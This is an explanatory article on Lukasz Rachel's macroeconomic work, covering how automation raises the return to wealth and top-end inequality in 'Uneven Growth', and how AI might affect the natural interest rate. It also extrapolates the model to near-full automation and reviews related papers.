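# Lukasz Rachel's work on automation and wealth, and what it implies for advanced AI

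## How does automation raise wealth inequality in "Uneven Growth"?

Lukasz Rachel is a macroeconomist and assistant professor at University College London. Rachel worked at the Bank of England from 2008 to 2021, according to a profile page at RFBerlin, a Berlin research institute.

Most economists who study automation have looked at wages and at which workers machines help or replace. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Rachel, Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University also consider the people who own the machines. They argue that automation causes a lasting rise in the return to wealth, the yearly rate that households earn on what they own. Large fortunes then grow even larger relative to the economy, and owners receive part of the productivity gain that might have gone into pay.

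"Uneven Growth" was written with recent US history in mind. Over about forty years, the economy grew at roughly 2% a year, but incomes in the lower half of the distribution stagnated, while incomes at the 95th percentile doubled and those of the top 1% tripled.

### From tasks to a higher return

Economists divide national income into a labor share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. In the model, this split depends on which tasks machines do. Each type of worker has a set of tasks, and firms use machines for the ones machines can do whenever that costs less. For example, software might take over an office worker's accounts and record searches, leaving the worker to deal with customers. Automation means an increase in the range of tasks that capital can do. The capital share equals the average fraction of tasks that machines do, weighted by how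 much each type of work matters to output.

Automation raises the demand for capital relative to labor. The effect of this depends on capital supply, meaning how much wealth households are willing to build up at each rate of return. Moll and colleagues depart from the textbook model here by adding dissipation shocks, random events that wipe out a household's wealth. A shock can stand for a death without heirs, a business failure, or a generation that spends the inheritance. Afterwards the household starts again with only its wages.

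Since every household has at some point had only its wages, all the capital in the economy comes from wages that somebody saved, and households have to keep rebuilding it. They need a reason to. In the model, a household that escapes the shocks builds up its wealth at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ a year. Here r is the return to wealth. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how heavily households mark down the future. The last symbol, σ (sigma), measures how reluctant they are to shift consumption from one year to another. If r only equalled ρ, nobody would accumulate anything and the shocks would eat away the capital stock. For the total to hold steady, saving has to replace what the shocks remove:

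(r − ρ)/σ × (K + W/r) = p × K

K is the capital stock, W is the yearly wage bill, W/r is the value today of all future wages, and p is the yearly rate at which dissipation shocks arrive. Rearranging gives the central formula:

r = ρ + pσ × (net capital share)

The net capital share, rK/(rK + W), is the capital share after subtracting depreciation and, in a growing economy, the investment needed to keep pace with growth. For the United States, Moll and colleagues set σ at 2 and p at 4.5%, so that a household loses its fortune about once every 22 years on average. Since pσ is then 9%, a net capital share of 0.2 puts the return 1.8 percentage points above the discount rate, and each additional ten percentage points of net capital share adds 0.9 points.

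Automation raises the net capital share. The return on capital must also rise, because households will hold the extra capital only if they earn more on it. The return stays higher for as long as machines do the automated tasks.

By contrast, the standard representative-household model treats all households as one saver who never has to start over, so p is zero and the formula becomes r = ρ. Technology can raise the return for a while, but saving then rises until the return falls back to its original level. The long-run return depends on patience (and, in a growing economy, on the growth rate), regardless of what machines can do.

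The result therefore depends on p, and a shock that takes a household's entire wealth is plainly a simplification. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Online Appendix to "Uneven Growth"*, derive the same kind of equation from several more concrete stories. In one, people die at random and leave their wealth to an insurance company. In another, nobody loses anything, but new households keep arriving with no assets. In a third, parents sometimes care nothing for their children. In the fourth, investment projects suddenly become obsolete, and each household must hold a single project. If an investment company could pool all the projects and pay everyone a safe average, the economy would behave like the representative-household model again and the mechanism would disappear. The theory thus needs families who cannot fully insure their fortunes or pass them on intact forever. That seems a mild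 assumption, but the size of p is much harder to determine.

### Where the productivity gain goes

When production gets cheaper, somebody receives the saving. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, it goes either into wages or into what firms pay for the use of capital. That gives a formula for the average wage:

wage change = (productivity gain − capital share × rise in the rental cost of capital) / labor share

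The rental cost of capital is the return plus depreciation. In the US calibration it starts at 11.5%, with a 6.5% return and 5% depreciation. If productivity rises by 2.5% and the rental cost rises by a tenth, or a little over one percentage point, the percentage change in average wages is (2.5 − 0.345 × 10) / 0.655, where 0.345 is the capital share and 0.655 is the labor share. This is a fall of about 1.5%, though Moll and colleagues give roughly 1% for the same numbers. If the rental cost had not changed, as in the long run of the representative-household model, the same productivity gain would have raised average wages by 3.8%.

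Small changes in the inputs can determine whether average wages rise or fall, though. With these numbers, average wages break even when the rental cost rises by 7.2%, or about 0.8 of a percentage point from 11.5%. In the full simulation the return rises by slightly less, from 6.5% to 7.2%, yet average wages are still 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run. The formula is a first-order approximation, and its result depends on the capital share used. The starting share gives a 0.6% rise in average wages, while the final share of 0.43 gives a 0.2% fall. It is safer to conclude that average pay stagnates than that it falls. Even stagnation is striking, since output per worker rises by 11% in the simulation.

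In this account, automation lowers wages only if the productivity gain is small relative to the number of tasks automated and capital supply is sluggish. The gain is small when, for example, a machine does a job only somewhat more cheaply than the person did. Moll and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of automation, the average wage falls if p is above a threshold and rises if p is below it.

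The same logic explains how automation could have lowered the labor share without the investment boom that critics often say it should have caused. If the return had not changed, the rise in the US capital share would have required 25% more capital per unit of output. With the rental cost up by a percentage point, it requires only 15% more. The rest of the rise in the capital share comes from owners earning more on each unit of capital.

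### Why the largest fortunes pull away

A higher return makes wealth more concentrated because households own different amounts, which happens because the shocks hit them at different times. At any moment, some households' wealth has compounded for decades without a shock, while others have just started accumulating wealth again.

The result is a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of wealth reduces the number of households by the same factor. Its tail index, a number between 0 and 1, measures inequality at the very top, with higher values meaning more concentration. In the model, the tail index equals the rate at which surviving fortunes grow, (r − ρ)/σ, divided by the rate p at which shocks destroy them. Substituting the formula for r cancels p and σ, leaving capital's net share of income. If that share rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the tail indices of income and of wealth (counting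 the value of future wages) also rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

If everyone earned the same wage, incomes would follow an exact Pareto distribution. The top 1% would then receive about 12% of all income when the tail index is 0.54, and about 20% when it is 0.65.

Wages still affect who reaches the highest incomes, but they matter less as automation raises the capital share. When the net capital share is 0.20, a worker who earns twice as much as another is 32 times as likely to reach the top. At 0.25, that worker is 16 times as likely, and the top includes more people whose wealth has grown for a long time.

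The mechanism in "Uneven Growth" differs from an older argument about capital's share of income. Capital income is more unequal than wages, so if more of national income goes to capital, total income becomes more unequal, even if nobody's share of the capital changes. Meade (1964) applied this argument to automation in Britain in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*. In 1959 the richest 5% received about 66% of property income but only 17% of earnings. Meade calculated that if automation cut the share of earnings in personal income from 85% to 75%, their share of total income would rise from 24% to 29%. Thomas Piketty revived the argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014).

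Moll and colleagues accept that a higher capital share raises the top 1%'s share of income, but find that this explains little of the increase. In the United States in 1980, the top 1% of earners received about 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labor income. Because of this seven-point gap, one more point of net capital share adds only about 0.07 points to their share of total income. That share rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012. Shifting income from labor to capital cannot produce a change of that size unless capital ownership or wages also become more unequal.

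However, the effect is small because of the American figures, not because of the argument itself. Meade estimated that the top 1% in Britain received 47% of property income and 6% of earnings, which makes the effect there about six times as strong per point. If the new mechanism does concentrate ownership, it also widens the gap between these two shares, on which the old mechanism depends, so the two would reinforce each other.

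### Falling interest rates

Falling interest rates seem to contradict the theory that automation raises the return to wealth. Rachel studied the decline with the economist Lawrence Summers. The usual measure is the natural rate of interest, the real return on safe assets that keeps the economy in balance in the medium to long term. In the estimate that Moll and colleagues use, this rate fell by about 3 percentage points in the United States between 1960 and 2020.

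"Uneven Growth" argues that rich households do not keep their wealth in safe bonds. In an extended version of the model, only a minority of households, the investors, can own business capital, which is risky. Everyone else holds bonds. Inequality at the top depends on the return on investors' whole portfolio, and a fall in the bond rate can raise that return because investors borrow. Counting the debts of the businesses they own, American households at the top hold about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. With that much borrowing, each percentage-point fall in the interest rate adds 0.3 percentage points to the return on their own wealth.

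Growth matters as well. In a growing economy a fortune pulls ahead only if it grows faster than everyone else's income. The relevant quantity is the return gap, the part of the return to wealth that exceeds what impatience and economic growth explain:

return gap = return on investors' wealth − ρ − σ × growth rate

Piketty's well-known "r − g" is the special case in which households do not discount the future and σ equals 1.

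Three measures of the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Moll and colleagues combine such returns with the portfolios of the top 1% and estimate that since 1980 the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5. The fall in safe rates therefore doesn't refute their argument, because the return that matters for top fortunes rose.

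The return gap moved in the direction the theory requires, but the measurements don't show how much of the increase automation caused. Based on the two ranges, a point or more of it comes from slower trend growth, which the formula multiplies by two because σ is 2. Some of the rest comes from cheaper borrowing, which in the model is mostly due to other causes, such as an ageing population or savings from abroad.

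### The United States from 1980 to 2014

To see how much automation could explain, Moll and colleagues ran the extended model on American data. They divided workers into a hundred groups by wage and assigned automation to each group according to how much of its pay came from routine jobs, which software and industrial equipment replace most easily. They then set the total amount of automation so that the capital share rose from 34.5% to 42.8%, as it did among US non-financial corporations between 1980 and 2014. In the model, each automated task became 30% cheaper, which raised productivity across the whole economy by only 2.4%, about a tenth of the productivity growth in those years.

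Wages fall for everyone below the 80th percentile of the wage distribution. The worst-hit workers, around the 25th percentile, lose 10%, while those at the 95th gain 7%. When income from capital is included, households below the median have 5–10% less income than before, and those between the median and the 80th percentile see little change. Income rises by 20% in the lower half of the top 1% and by about 55% for the top 0.1%. When Moll and colleagues simulated the same automation in the representative-household model, every group gained between 10% and 18%.

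In this exercise, the return gap rises from 4 to 5.2 percentage points, a smaller rise than the one measured in the data. This raises the tail index of income from 0.54 to 0.65. In the data, the index rose from 0.54 in 1980 to about 0.70 in 2007, so the model produces roughly 70% of the observed rise (the paper's introduction gives 75%).

The starting value of 0.54 is an input. The simple model, in which the tail index equals the net capital share, would give about 0.2, far below anything in American data. To reach 0.54, Moll and colleagues added investment risk, which lets a lucky few earn high returns for many years. They set the share of households who invest at 6.6% and the yearly risk on capital at 7.7% to match the 1980 figure. The model predicts the change from there. Most of that change, from 0.54 to 0.63, comes from the higher return, and the rest comes from investors taking on more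 risk in response.

The result also depends on p, which Moll and colleagues set at 4.5% so that a one-point rise in the return would eventually increase the supply of capital by about 50%. They regard this as cautious, since much of the evidence points to a less responsive supply, which would strengthen their result.

The largest assumption is that automation caused the entire fall in the labor share. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that other forces contributed, including rising markups, the margin by which firms' prices exceed their costs. In the model, higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have much the same effect on top fortunes. The calibration therefore estimates what automation would have done to incomes if it alone had reduced the labor share. If automation caused only half of the fall, its contribution to inequality would be correspondingly smaller. The figures also compare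 two steady states of the economy, and the model moves from one to the other much more slowly than American inequality rose.

The model's pattern broadly matches the data, where incomes also stagnate at the bottom because wages do, and rise sharply at the very top. But incomes at the top 0.1% grew by an average of 5% of their 1980 level each year until 2012, or about 160% in all. Part of that increase came from general economic growth, which the exercise leaves out, and part came from pay. In the model, wages add little to income growth at the top, or even reduce it, because many investors with modest salaries join the top group, whereas in the data high earners' wages clearly contributed. Moll and colleagues conclude that other kinds of technical change, which favor the most skilled, must have contributed alongside automation.

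Estimates differ on how much of the rise in top incomes came from capital. In tax records, capital accounts for around 60% of income growth for the top 0.1% between 1980 and 2012. That figure drops to 30% if most of the profits of S-corporations, private companies whose profits appear on their owners' personal tax returns, are counted as pay for the owners' work. Tax records also miss a good deal of capital income, such as profits that companies retain. Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman built a second dataset that estimates the missing income so that the total matches national income. In that dataset, capital's share at the very top reaches about 70%, and reclassifying the S-corporation profits hardly changes it. The mechanism in *Uneven Growth* works through capital income, so its importance for the American economy depends a good deal on which dataset is more accurate.

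## What has Rachel said about AI?

Rachel's main statements on AI came in 2025 and 2026, after "Uneven Growth", and concern interest rates more than inequality. The fullest is *What Next for r*?* (Rachel 2025), a paper in the journal of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In it, Rachel asks where the natural rate of interest in the advanced economies is heading after falling for half a century. AI is one of six developments that might push it back up.

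### Supply and demand for capital

As in "Uneven Growth", the interest rate balances capital supply against the demand for capital. But nobody in the 2025 model loses a fortune to a dissipation shock. People work, retire and die, and they save mostly for retirement. On the other side of the market is capital demand, the wealth that firms and governments absorb at each interest rate:

capital demand = physical capital + government debt + value of future profits

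The natural rate, r*, is the safe rate at which capital supply equals capital demand. Profits here are what firms earn by charging more than their costs. Ignoring taxes, investors pay roughly this much for a claim to them:

value of future profits = yearly profits / (r* + risk premium − growth rate)

The risk premium is the extra return that investors require on risky assets. If r* is 0.6%, and the premium and growth are at the model's long-run values of 4.5% and 1.4%, a claim to profits that start at $1 a year is worth about $27. If growth were a quarter of a percentage point faster, the claim would be worth $29. Faster growth therefore gives households more wealth to hold, and the interest rate has to rise before they will hold it.

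Rachel estimates that r* fell from about 5% in 1970 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, wealth rose from about three times yearly GDP to about six. Slower growth and longer retirements explain much of both changes. The estimate describes a "business-as-usual" path, which leaves out AI and other recent shocks. On that path, r* drifts toward zero by 2050.

The 0.6% estimate is uncertain, and Rachel prefers a range of 0 to 1.2%. The 0.6% figure assumes that events such as the growth slowdown took people by surprise. If people in the model foresee everything, today's rate is 1.2%. In a comment published with the paper, Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed used a purely statistical method and got about 0.3% for 2024, with a wide 68% range from about −0.5% to above 1%.

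### The AI scenario of 2025

In Rachel's AI scenario, productivity grows 0.75 percentage points a year faster for a decade and 0.25 points faster after that, markups rise by 2 points, and the labor share gradually falls by up to 1.1 points. Rachel calls the growth boost large but in the middle of current guesses. Productivity growth in the model slows from 2.8% a year in 1970 to 1.4% in the long run, so AI would offset about half of that slowdown for ten years.

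With these assumptions, r* ends up about a percentage point higher than on the business-as-usual path. The rise is gradual, and *US Neutral Rate Likely To Remain Low*, a report by the financial news service MNI, gives Rachel's estimate as perhaps one point over five years. Only one other scenario, a loss of confidence in government bonds after the recent inflation, has as large an effect. Even with the AI boost, r* would stay well below its level of roughly 3% before the 2008 financial crisis. In the model, it returns to that level only if all six scenarios happen at once.

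Rachel explained the reasoning in a December 2025 Brookings podcast episode, *Is the neutral rate of interest going ready to start climbing*. AI is likely to make people more productive, which raises growth. It may also favor the largest firms, which have the most data and the resources to use it, so markets could become more concentrated. Like earlier automation, it may shift some tasks from people to machines.

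All three changes raise r* in the long run. When growth picks up, firms want more capital, and households that expect higher incomes save less. Higher markups make company shares more valuable, so there is more wealth for households to hold. More automation means more machines to finance. In Rachel's model, though, an unexpected rise in markups lowers r* for a time before raising it.

Growth seems to matter most. In the podcast, Rachel estimates that one extra point of growth raises r* by about 1.5 points. By that rule, 0.75 points of extra growth would raise r* by about 1.1 points, and the 0.25 points that remain after the first decade would raise it by about 0.4. These figures are rough because the rule describes a permanent change in growth.

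The size of the growth effect is also the part of the paper most open to challenge. Adrien Auclert, a Stanford economist who discussed the paper at the Brookings conference, thought its approach was clearly right, but warned in *Discussion of "What next for r\*?"* (2025) that the model may misjudge how strongly each force affects saving. One reason is that people in the model retire at random, so some stop work in their twenties while others are still working at 200.

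In the published version of the comments, Auclert raised an objection that matters more for AI. In Rachel's model, faster growth makes each person's income climb more steeply, so people can save less now and rely on higher pay later. Auclert and three co-authors assume instead that faster growth gives each new generation a higher starting wage without changing how pay rises over a career, so nobody has a reason to save less in anticipation. Slower productivity growth lowered r* by 2.15 points in Rachel's model and by 1.03 points in theirs, although theirs covers only the United States and a slightly different period. If AI mainly raises the pay of people who have not yet started work, its effect on r* could be about half of what Rachel calculates.

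Rachel also mentions that AI could lower r*, because a technological revolution creates uncertainty and households may save more as a precaution. The AI scenario does not include this effect. Rachel told the conference that the model is meant to show how r* responds to particular effects of AI, not to pinpoint what has happened, so the one-point figure is best read as the result of a given set of assumptions.

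### Two scenarios at the Bank of England

Rachel (2026) presented *What next for r*?* at a Bank of England conference on transformative AI in June 2026. It includes the same scenario and adds a more pessimistic one, with less growth, more automation and more market power.

| | First scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productivity growth per year | 0.75 points for a decade, then 0.25 | 0.25 points |
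| Markup | 14% to 16% | 14% to 20% |
| Capital share | 34% to 35% | 34% to 38% |
| Labor share (calculated) | 58% to 56% | 58% to 52% |

The capital share in the table is capital's share of production costs, which excludes profits from markups. The last row uses the model's formula for the labor share, which is one minus the capital share, all divided by one plus the markup. Under this formula, the labor share falls by about 2 points in the first scenario, more than the 1.1 points stated in the 2025 paper, and by about 6 points in the pessimistic scenario.

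Despite these differences, the two scenarios seem to raise r* by similar amounts. Rachel charts the effects on axes that run up to 1 percentage point for the first scenario and 0.9 for the second. The causes differ. By the rule from the podcast, growth would add only about 0.4 points in the pessimistic scenario, so automation and markups probably account for much of the rest.

Ambrogio Cesa-Bianchi, a Bank of England economist on the same panel, was more reserved. Asked what AI does to r*, he answered "it depends" and stressed the need to understand the assumptions behind any estimate (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026, *Panel Discussion on Long-term R*). Rachel's two scenarios support that answer, since they produce a similar interest rate for different reasons.

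Both scenarios are modest for a conference on transformative AI, and neither describes an economy in which AI does most of the work. Workers still receive more than half of output in the pessimistic scenario, and even in the first, productivity grows more slowly than it did in 1970.

### Has AI already raised interest rates?

Long-term interest rates have risen sharply since the pandemic. In the podcast, Rachel suggested that markets might already be pricing in some of the AI boom, but stressed that other explanations were possible. Rachel made a similar point in a July 2026 interview with Moore for MNI, *AI Raises Rates Before Boosting Growth*, saying that AI may already have pushed up the neutral rate, while most of the boost to growth is likely still to come.

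That order of events is possible because firms have to pay for data centers before the data centers raise productivity, and households that expect to be richer can start spending early. Long-term bond yields can move even earlier, because they depend on the short-term rates investors expect in future years. But Del Negro doubted that AI could explain a sudden jump. In Rachel's simulations, AI raises r* gradually, whereas Del Negro estimates that the global rate rose by about 0.8 points between 2019 and 2024.

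If investors think AI will raise future interest rates, news about AI should change their expectations. Jens Christensen of the San Francisco Fed and Glenn Rudebusch of Brookings tested this in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026). They looked at 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They used four daily estimates of r*, all derived from US government bond prices. Each measures the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead.

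Between their low points in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025, the four estimates rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch then added up only the changes in the three days around each AI release, and found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant for three of the four estimates, two of them only at the 10% level.

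This result is some evidence against the idea that AI had already raised the rate. The gradual build-up in Rachel's model doesn't explain it, because a measure of rates five to ten years ahead should respond as soon as investors change their expectations. The timing also fits poorly, since most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, partly before ChatGPT was released.

Still, a release date is an imperfect measure of good news. Investors usually know that a new model is coming, so they react to whether it is better or worse than they expected. A disappointing release could lower their growth forecasts even while AI was raising those forecasts over the year as a whole. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that expectations may shift through earnings calls, rumors and gradual adoption. Their method also doesn't find any other cause for most of the rise. News about government budgets accounts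 for about a fifth of it, and the estimates fell around Federal Reserve meetings too.

It is unclear why rates fell around the releases. Christensen and Rudebusch mention Rachel's point about precautionary saving but find no support for it in data on saving rates. Their data end in September 2025, so they do not cover how markets responded to the much more capable models of 2026. For the period they do cover, the evidence is against a large upward effect of AI on r* but does not rule one out.

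### What the scenarios imply for inequality

Rachel says little about inequality in this work. The 2025 paper states that AI may shift income away from labor, and in the podcast Rachel expects the biggest firms to benefit most. Neither remark is about which households would own the gains. The paper explicitly leaves the rise in inequality out of its model, and the June 2026 scenarios change only growth, markups and the capital share.

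The 2022 formula can supply part of what is missing, although this is an inference that Rachel has not made. How a higher return affects the return gap, and therefore top fortunes, depends on why the return rose.

In "Uneven Growth", half a percentage point of extra economic growth raises the return to wealth by one point. Fortunes that escape the dissipation shocks then grow half a point faster each year, but so do other people's incomes. The return gap is unchanged, and these fortunes grow no faster relative to incomes than before. If the return instead rises by one point because more of national income goes to capital, those fortunes still grow half a point faster, but economic growth doesn't change. After thirty years without a shock, such a fortune would be about 16% larger relative to the economy than without the rise in the return.

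On this reading, the pessimistic scenario is clearly the more unequal one, even if r* rises by a similar amount in both. In the 2022 calibration, ten extra points of net capital share add 0.9 points to the return. If capital gains the whole fall in the labor share, the return gap would widen by about 0.2 points in the first scenario and 0.6 in the pessimistic one. Markups count here as well as automation, as they do in the 2022 model. A shift of 6 points is large by historical standards, about three-quarters of the rise in the US corporate capital share between 1980 and 2014.

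These numbers are rough because they combine two models that differ in important ways. One extra point of growth raises the return by 2 points in the 2022 model and by about 1.5 in the 2025 model. Using 1.5, faster growth would slightly narrow the return gap, making the first scenario look even more equal.

The calculation also depends on the return on business capital rising with the safe rate. This happens in both AI scenarios because Rachel keeps the risk premium fixed. In the scenario where investors lose confidence in government bonds, r* rises by about a percentage point but the return on risky assets hardly changes, so business owners would gain little. A higher r* is therefore not by itself a sign of rising inequality.

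Inequality may in turn affect interest rates. Rachel cites estimates that rising inequality lowered r* by about one percentage point over the past thirty years, because a more unequal society wants to hold more wealth at any given rate. If AI concentrated wealth, the same force would offset part of the rise in r* in Rachel's scenarios, and the return gap would probably widen less too.

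## What happens to the mechanism when AI can do most work?

"Uneven Growth", by Moll and colleagues, studies a fairly small rise in the US capital share, from 34.5% to 42.8%. Even in Rachel's pessimistic AI scenario, workers receive more than half of output. AI that did most work could push the capital share far beyond either case. The baseline formulas still give answers at those shares, so they can show how strong the mechanism might become and where it stops making sense.

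### Extending the formulas

If everyone earns the same wage, the baseline model gives a simple formula for the top 1%:

top 1% share of income = 0.01^(1 − net capital share)

The table applies this formula and the return formula to net capital shares of up to 0.9, an extrapolation that Moll and colleagues did not make. It uses their values for p (4.5%), σ (2) and depreciation (5%). It also assumes a discount rate of 4.7%, which puts the return at 6.5% when the net capital share is 0.2.

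| Net capital share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do | 31% | 61% | 93% |
| Return above the discount rate | 1.8 points | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Yearly growth of a fortune that escapes the shocks | 0.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Top 1% share of income | 2.5% | 10% | 63% |

As the net capital share rises, the return rises linearly, but the top income share rises at an increasing rate. Dissipation shocks hit a fortune every 22 years on average. At a net capital share of 0.2, a fortune takes 77 years to double, so few double before a shock. At 0.9, doubling takes 17 years, so many fortunes double at least once before a shock.

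As the share rises, wages also matter less for who reaches the top. Double pay gives a worker a 32-fold advantage at a share of 0.2, but only a fourfold advantage at 0.5 and about a twofold one at 0.9.

The table is useful for the direction and shape of the effect, with most of the increase coming at very high capital shares, but its figures are not forecasts. The baseline model badly understates today's concentration. It gives the top 1% about 2.5% of income, while in the United States they received 20% in 2012. The extended model, which adds risky investments, fits the present much better, but it cannot replace the baseline here because its simple formula is an approximation for small capital shares. With the calibrated values, the formula gives a tail index of 0.66 at a net capital share of 0.15. The index would reach 1, where average wealth would be infinite, at a share of only about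 0.23.

### Where the extrapolation breaks

After a dissipation shock, a household in the model starts again by saving from its wages. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages, so without government support a household that lost its fortune would own nothing from then on. With p at 4.5%, only about 10% of households would still own anything after 50 years, and about 1% after 100 years. The stable distribution in "Uneven Growth" depends on new savers replacing lost fortunes, so it could not last under full automation.

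The formula for the return fails at the same point. As long as production needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the last, which eventually stops the capital stock from growing. Without workers, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so the return depends only on technology, however much people save. With the values in the table, capital would grow forever if the return on machines after depreciation were above 13.7% a year, and shrink forever if it were below. All the formulas assume a steady state, which would exist only if the return were exactly 13.7%.

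The model's assumption that each task always takes the same share of spending could fail well before full automation. That assumption is why capital's share of gross income equals the share of tasks that machines do. If automated goods became very cheap, people might spend a larger share of their money on whatever still required human work. Machines could then do 93% of tasks while workers kept far more than 7% of income.

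Greater inequality also doesn't have to mean lower pay. Under the wage equation, the average wage rises if productivity grows enough to outweigh the higher cost of capital. If the net capital share rose from 0.2 to 0.5, a total productivity gain of about 10% would keep the average wage unchanged in the long run. If it rose to 0.9, the gain would have to be about 31%. Any larger gain would raise average wages, even while the top 1% received most of the income. In the calibration of Moll and colleagues, automation raised productivity by only 2.4% between 1980 and 2014.

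These thresholds are low because the return cannot exceed the discount rate by more than nine percentage points, which limits how much of the gain owners can take through higher returns. But the thresholds apply only after households have built up the extra capital. The capital stock would have to grow almost threefold in the first case and about eighteenfold in the second. Until then, capital would be scarcer and wages lower. Even if the average did not change, the workers whom AI replaces could suffer large losses.

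### Speed and saving

Moll and colleagues concede that inequality rises too slowly in their model. Xavier Gabaix, Moll and two co-authors showed in 2016 that standard models in which large fortunes come from random growth have the same problem. Even at a net capital share of 0.9, a fortune growing at 4.1% a year takes 57 years to grow tenfold. If AI took over most work within a decade or two, the top income shares in the table would still be far off.

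Faster change is possible if some people persistently earn higher returns than others, or if returns rise with wealth. Studies of household wealth find both patterns. Moll and colleagues suggest that changes in asset prices, which their model leaves out, could also speed up change. If shares triple in value because investors expect AI profits, their owners become richer at once, without decades of saving. A fast AI transition would therefore probably work through channels that "Uneven Growth" does not include.

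Another problem is that in the model, the amount of wealth households supply at a given return does not depend on who earns the income. In a 2019 paper, the economist Ludwig Straub assumes that people with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. Automation that shifts income toward these people then increases the supply of capital as well as the demand for it, so the return rises by less. This would help wages, because capital would be cheaper and more plentiful. It is less clear that inequality would fall, because the extra saving belongs to people who are already rich. According to Moll and colleagues, that depends on whether rich households end up accumulating wealth faster.

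### Does AI raise the return to wealth?

The closest application of "Uneven Growth" to AI is *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025). It takes the model almost unchanged and fits it to the United Kingdom, using survey data on 28,588 workers. It keeps the dissipation shocks and the rising return but changes which workers the technology replaces. Over 60% of workers in the top tenth of incomes are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. Exposure to earlier automation followed roughly the reverse pattern.

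Rockall and colleagues first assumed that AI would raise the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 100 (one person has everything).

| Change in | Past automation | AI | AI that also makes exposed workers more productive | AI when firms choose how much to adopt |
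|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

AI narrows wage gaps in these scenarios because it mainly replaces well-paid work. But the people who do that work also own most of the shares and other risky assets, and the highest earners gain more in capital income than they lose in pay. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt much more, because replacing a well-paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one.

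In every column, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each point of capital share. Wealth inequality therefore seems to depend on how much income moves to capital, and little on whose work the machines take over. Rockall and colleagues chose the size of that shift in the first three columns. When firms decide on adoption, the model determines the shift, but the result still depends on an assumed 80% fall in the cost of adopting AI, which is based on the fall in industrial robot prices. Workers in the model also cannot change occupation or become unemployed, and AI creates no new kinds of job. The results are good evidence that wage and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence about how far either will move.

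Wealth in an automated economy can become concentrated for reasons other than a higher return. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulated 2,000 households as the share of tasks done by capital rose from 50% to about 95%. Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, calls "Uneven Growth" the closest earlier theory of automation and wealth, and adopts its idea that fortunes grow at random until something resets them. But in Wossnig's simulation, returns differ between households, and those with high returns tend to keep earning them for years.

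Without taxes, the wealth Gini in this simulation settles at about 63 and the richest 1% own about 24% of wealth. These results depend heavily on how much returns differ between households. If the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points instead of 5, the richest 1% own 12%, and if it is 7 points, they own 39%. Automation seems to concentrate wealth only slightly, since the Gini starts at about 60.

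The average return does not rise permanently either. Owners save most of their capital income, so capital grows from about three times yearly output to between eight and ten times. Competition eventually pushes the net return on ordinary machines down to zero. Only the companies that own the AI models keep a lasting surplus, because they can charge more than their costs. Wossnig puts this surplus at about an eighth of output, but presents the figure as an assumption about a mature market because the leading AI companies were still losing money.

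In Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, the return falls. Bayraktar, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, does not cite "Uneven Growth", although the numerical method comes from a paper that Moll co-wrote. Households in the model have high or low skills, own different amounts of wealth, and cannot fully insure against losing income. Firms decide how much to automate. Bayraktar compares two sets of assumptions with an economy that has no automation:

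| | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Total consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital stock | −20% | +63% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

In the adverse scenario, the return on capital drops from 13.8% to about 0.1%, almost entirely because Bayraktar assumes that AI makes existing equipment obsolete, tripling depreciation. In the productivity-led scenario, the return falls to roughly 10.6%, mostly because households save more and capital becomes plentiful. Even in this scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation. They own too little to benefit from higher profits.

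The adverse results rely on further assumptions that are hard to check. Bayraktar assumes that automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to become high-skilled. Total consumption at the same level of automation would be 46% higher if automation had no effect on this, and 91% higher if it made becoming high-skilled easier.

Neither Wossnig nor Bayraktar gives much reason to reject the mechanism in "Uneven Growth", because each leaves out something it depends on. Wossnig's owners keep saving even as the return on wealth disappears, whereas "Uneven Growth" assumes that households will hold more wealth only if the return is higher. Bayraktar fixes capital's weight in production at 36%, so automation cannot increase the demand for capital in the way it does when machines take over tasks. Still, the two papers show that a higher return is not guaranteed, and that poorer households can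 lose a great deal even if the return does not rise.

### Full automation and Piketty's argument

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a world in which AI and robots can do all work. They start from Piketty's work rather than "Uneven Growth". Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

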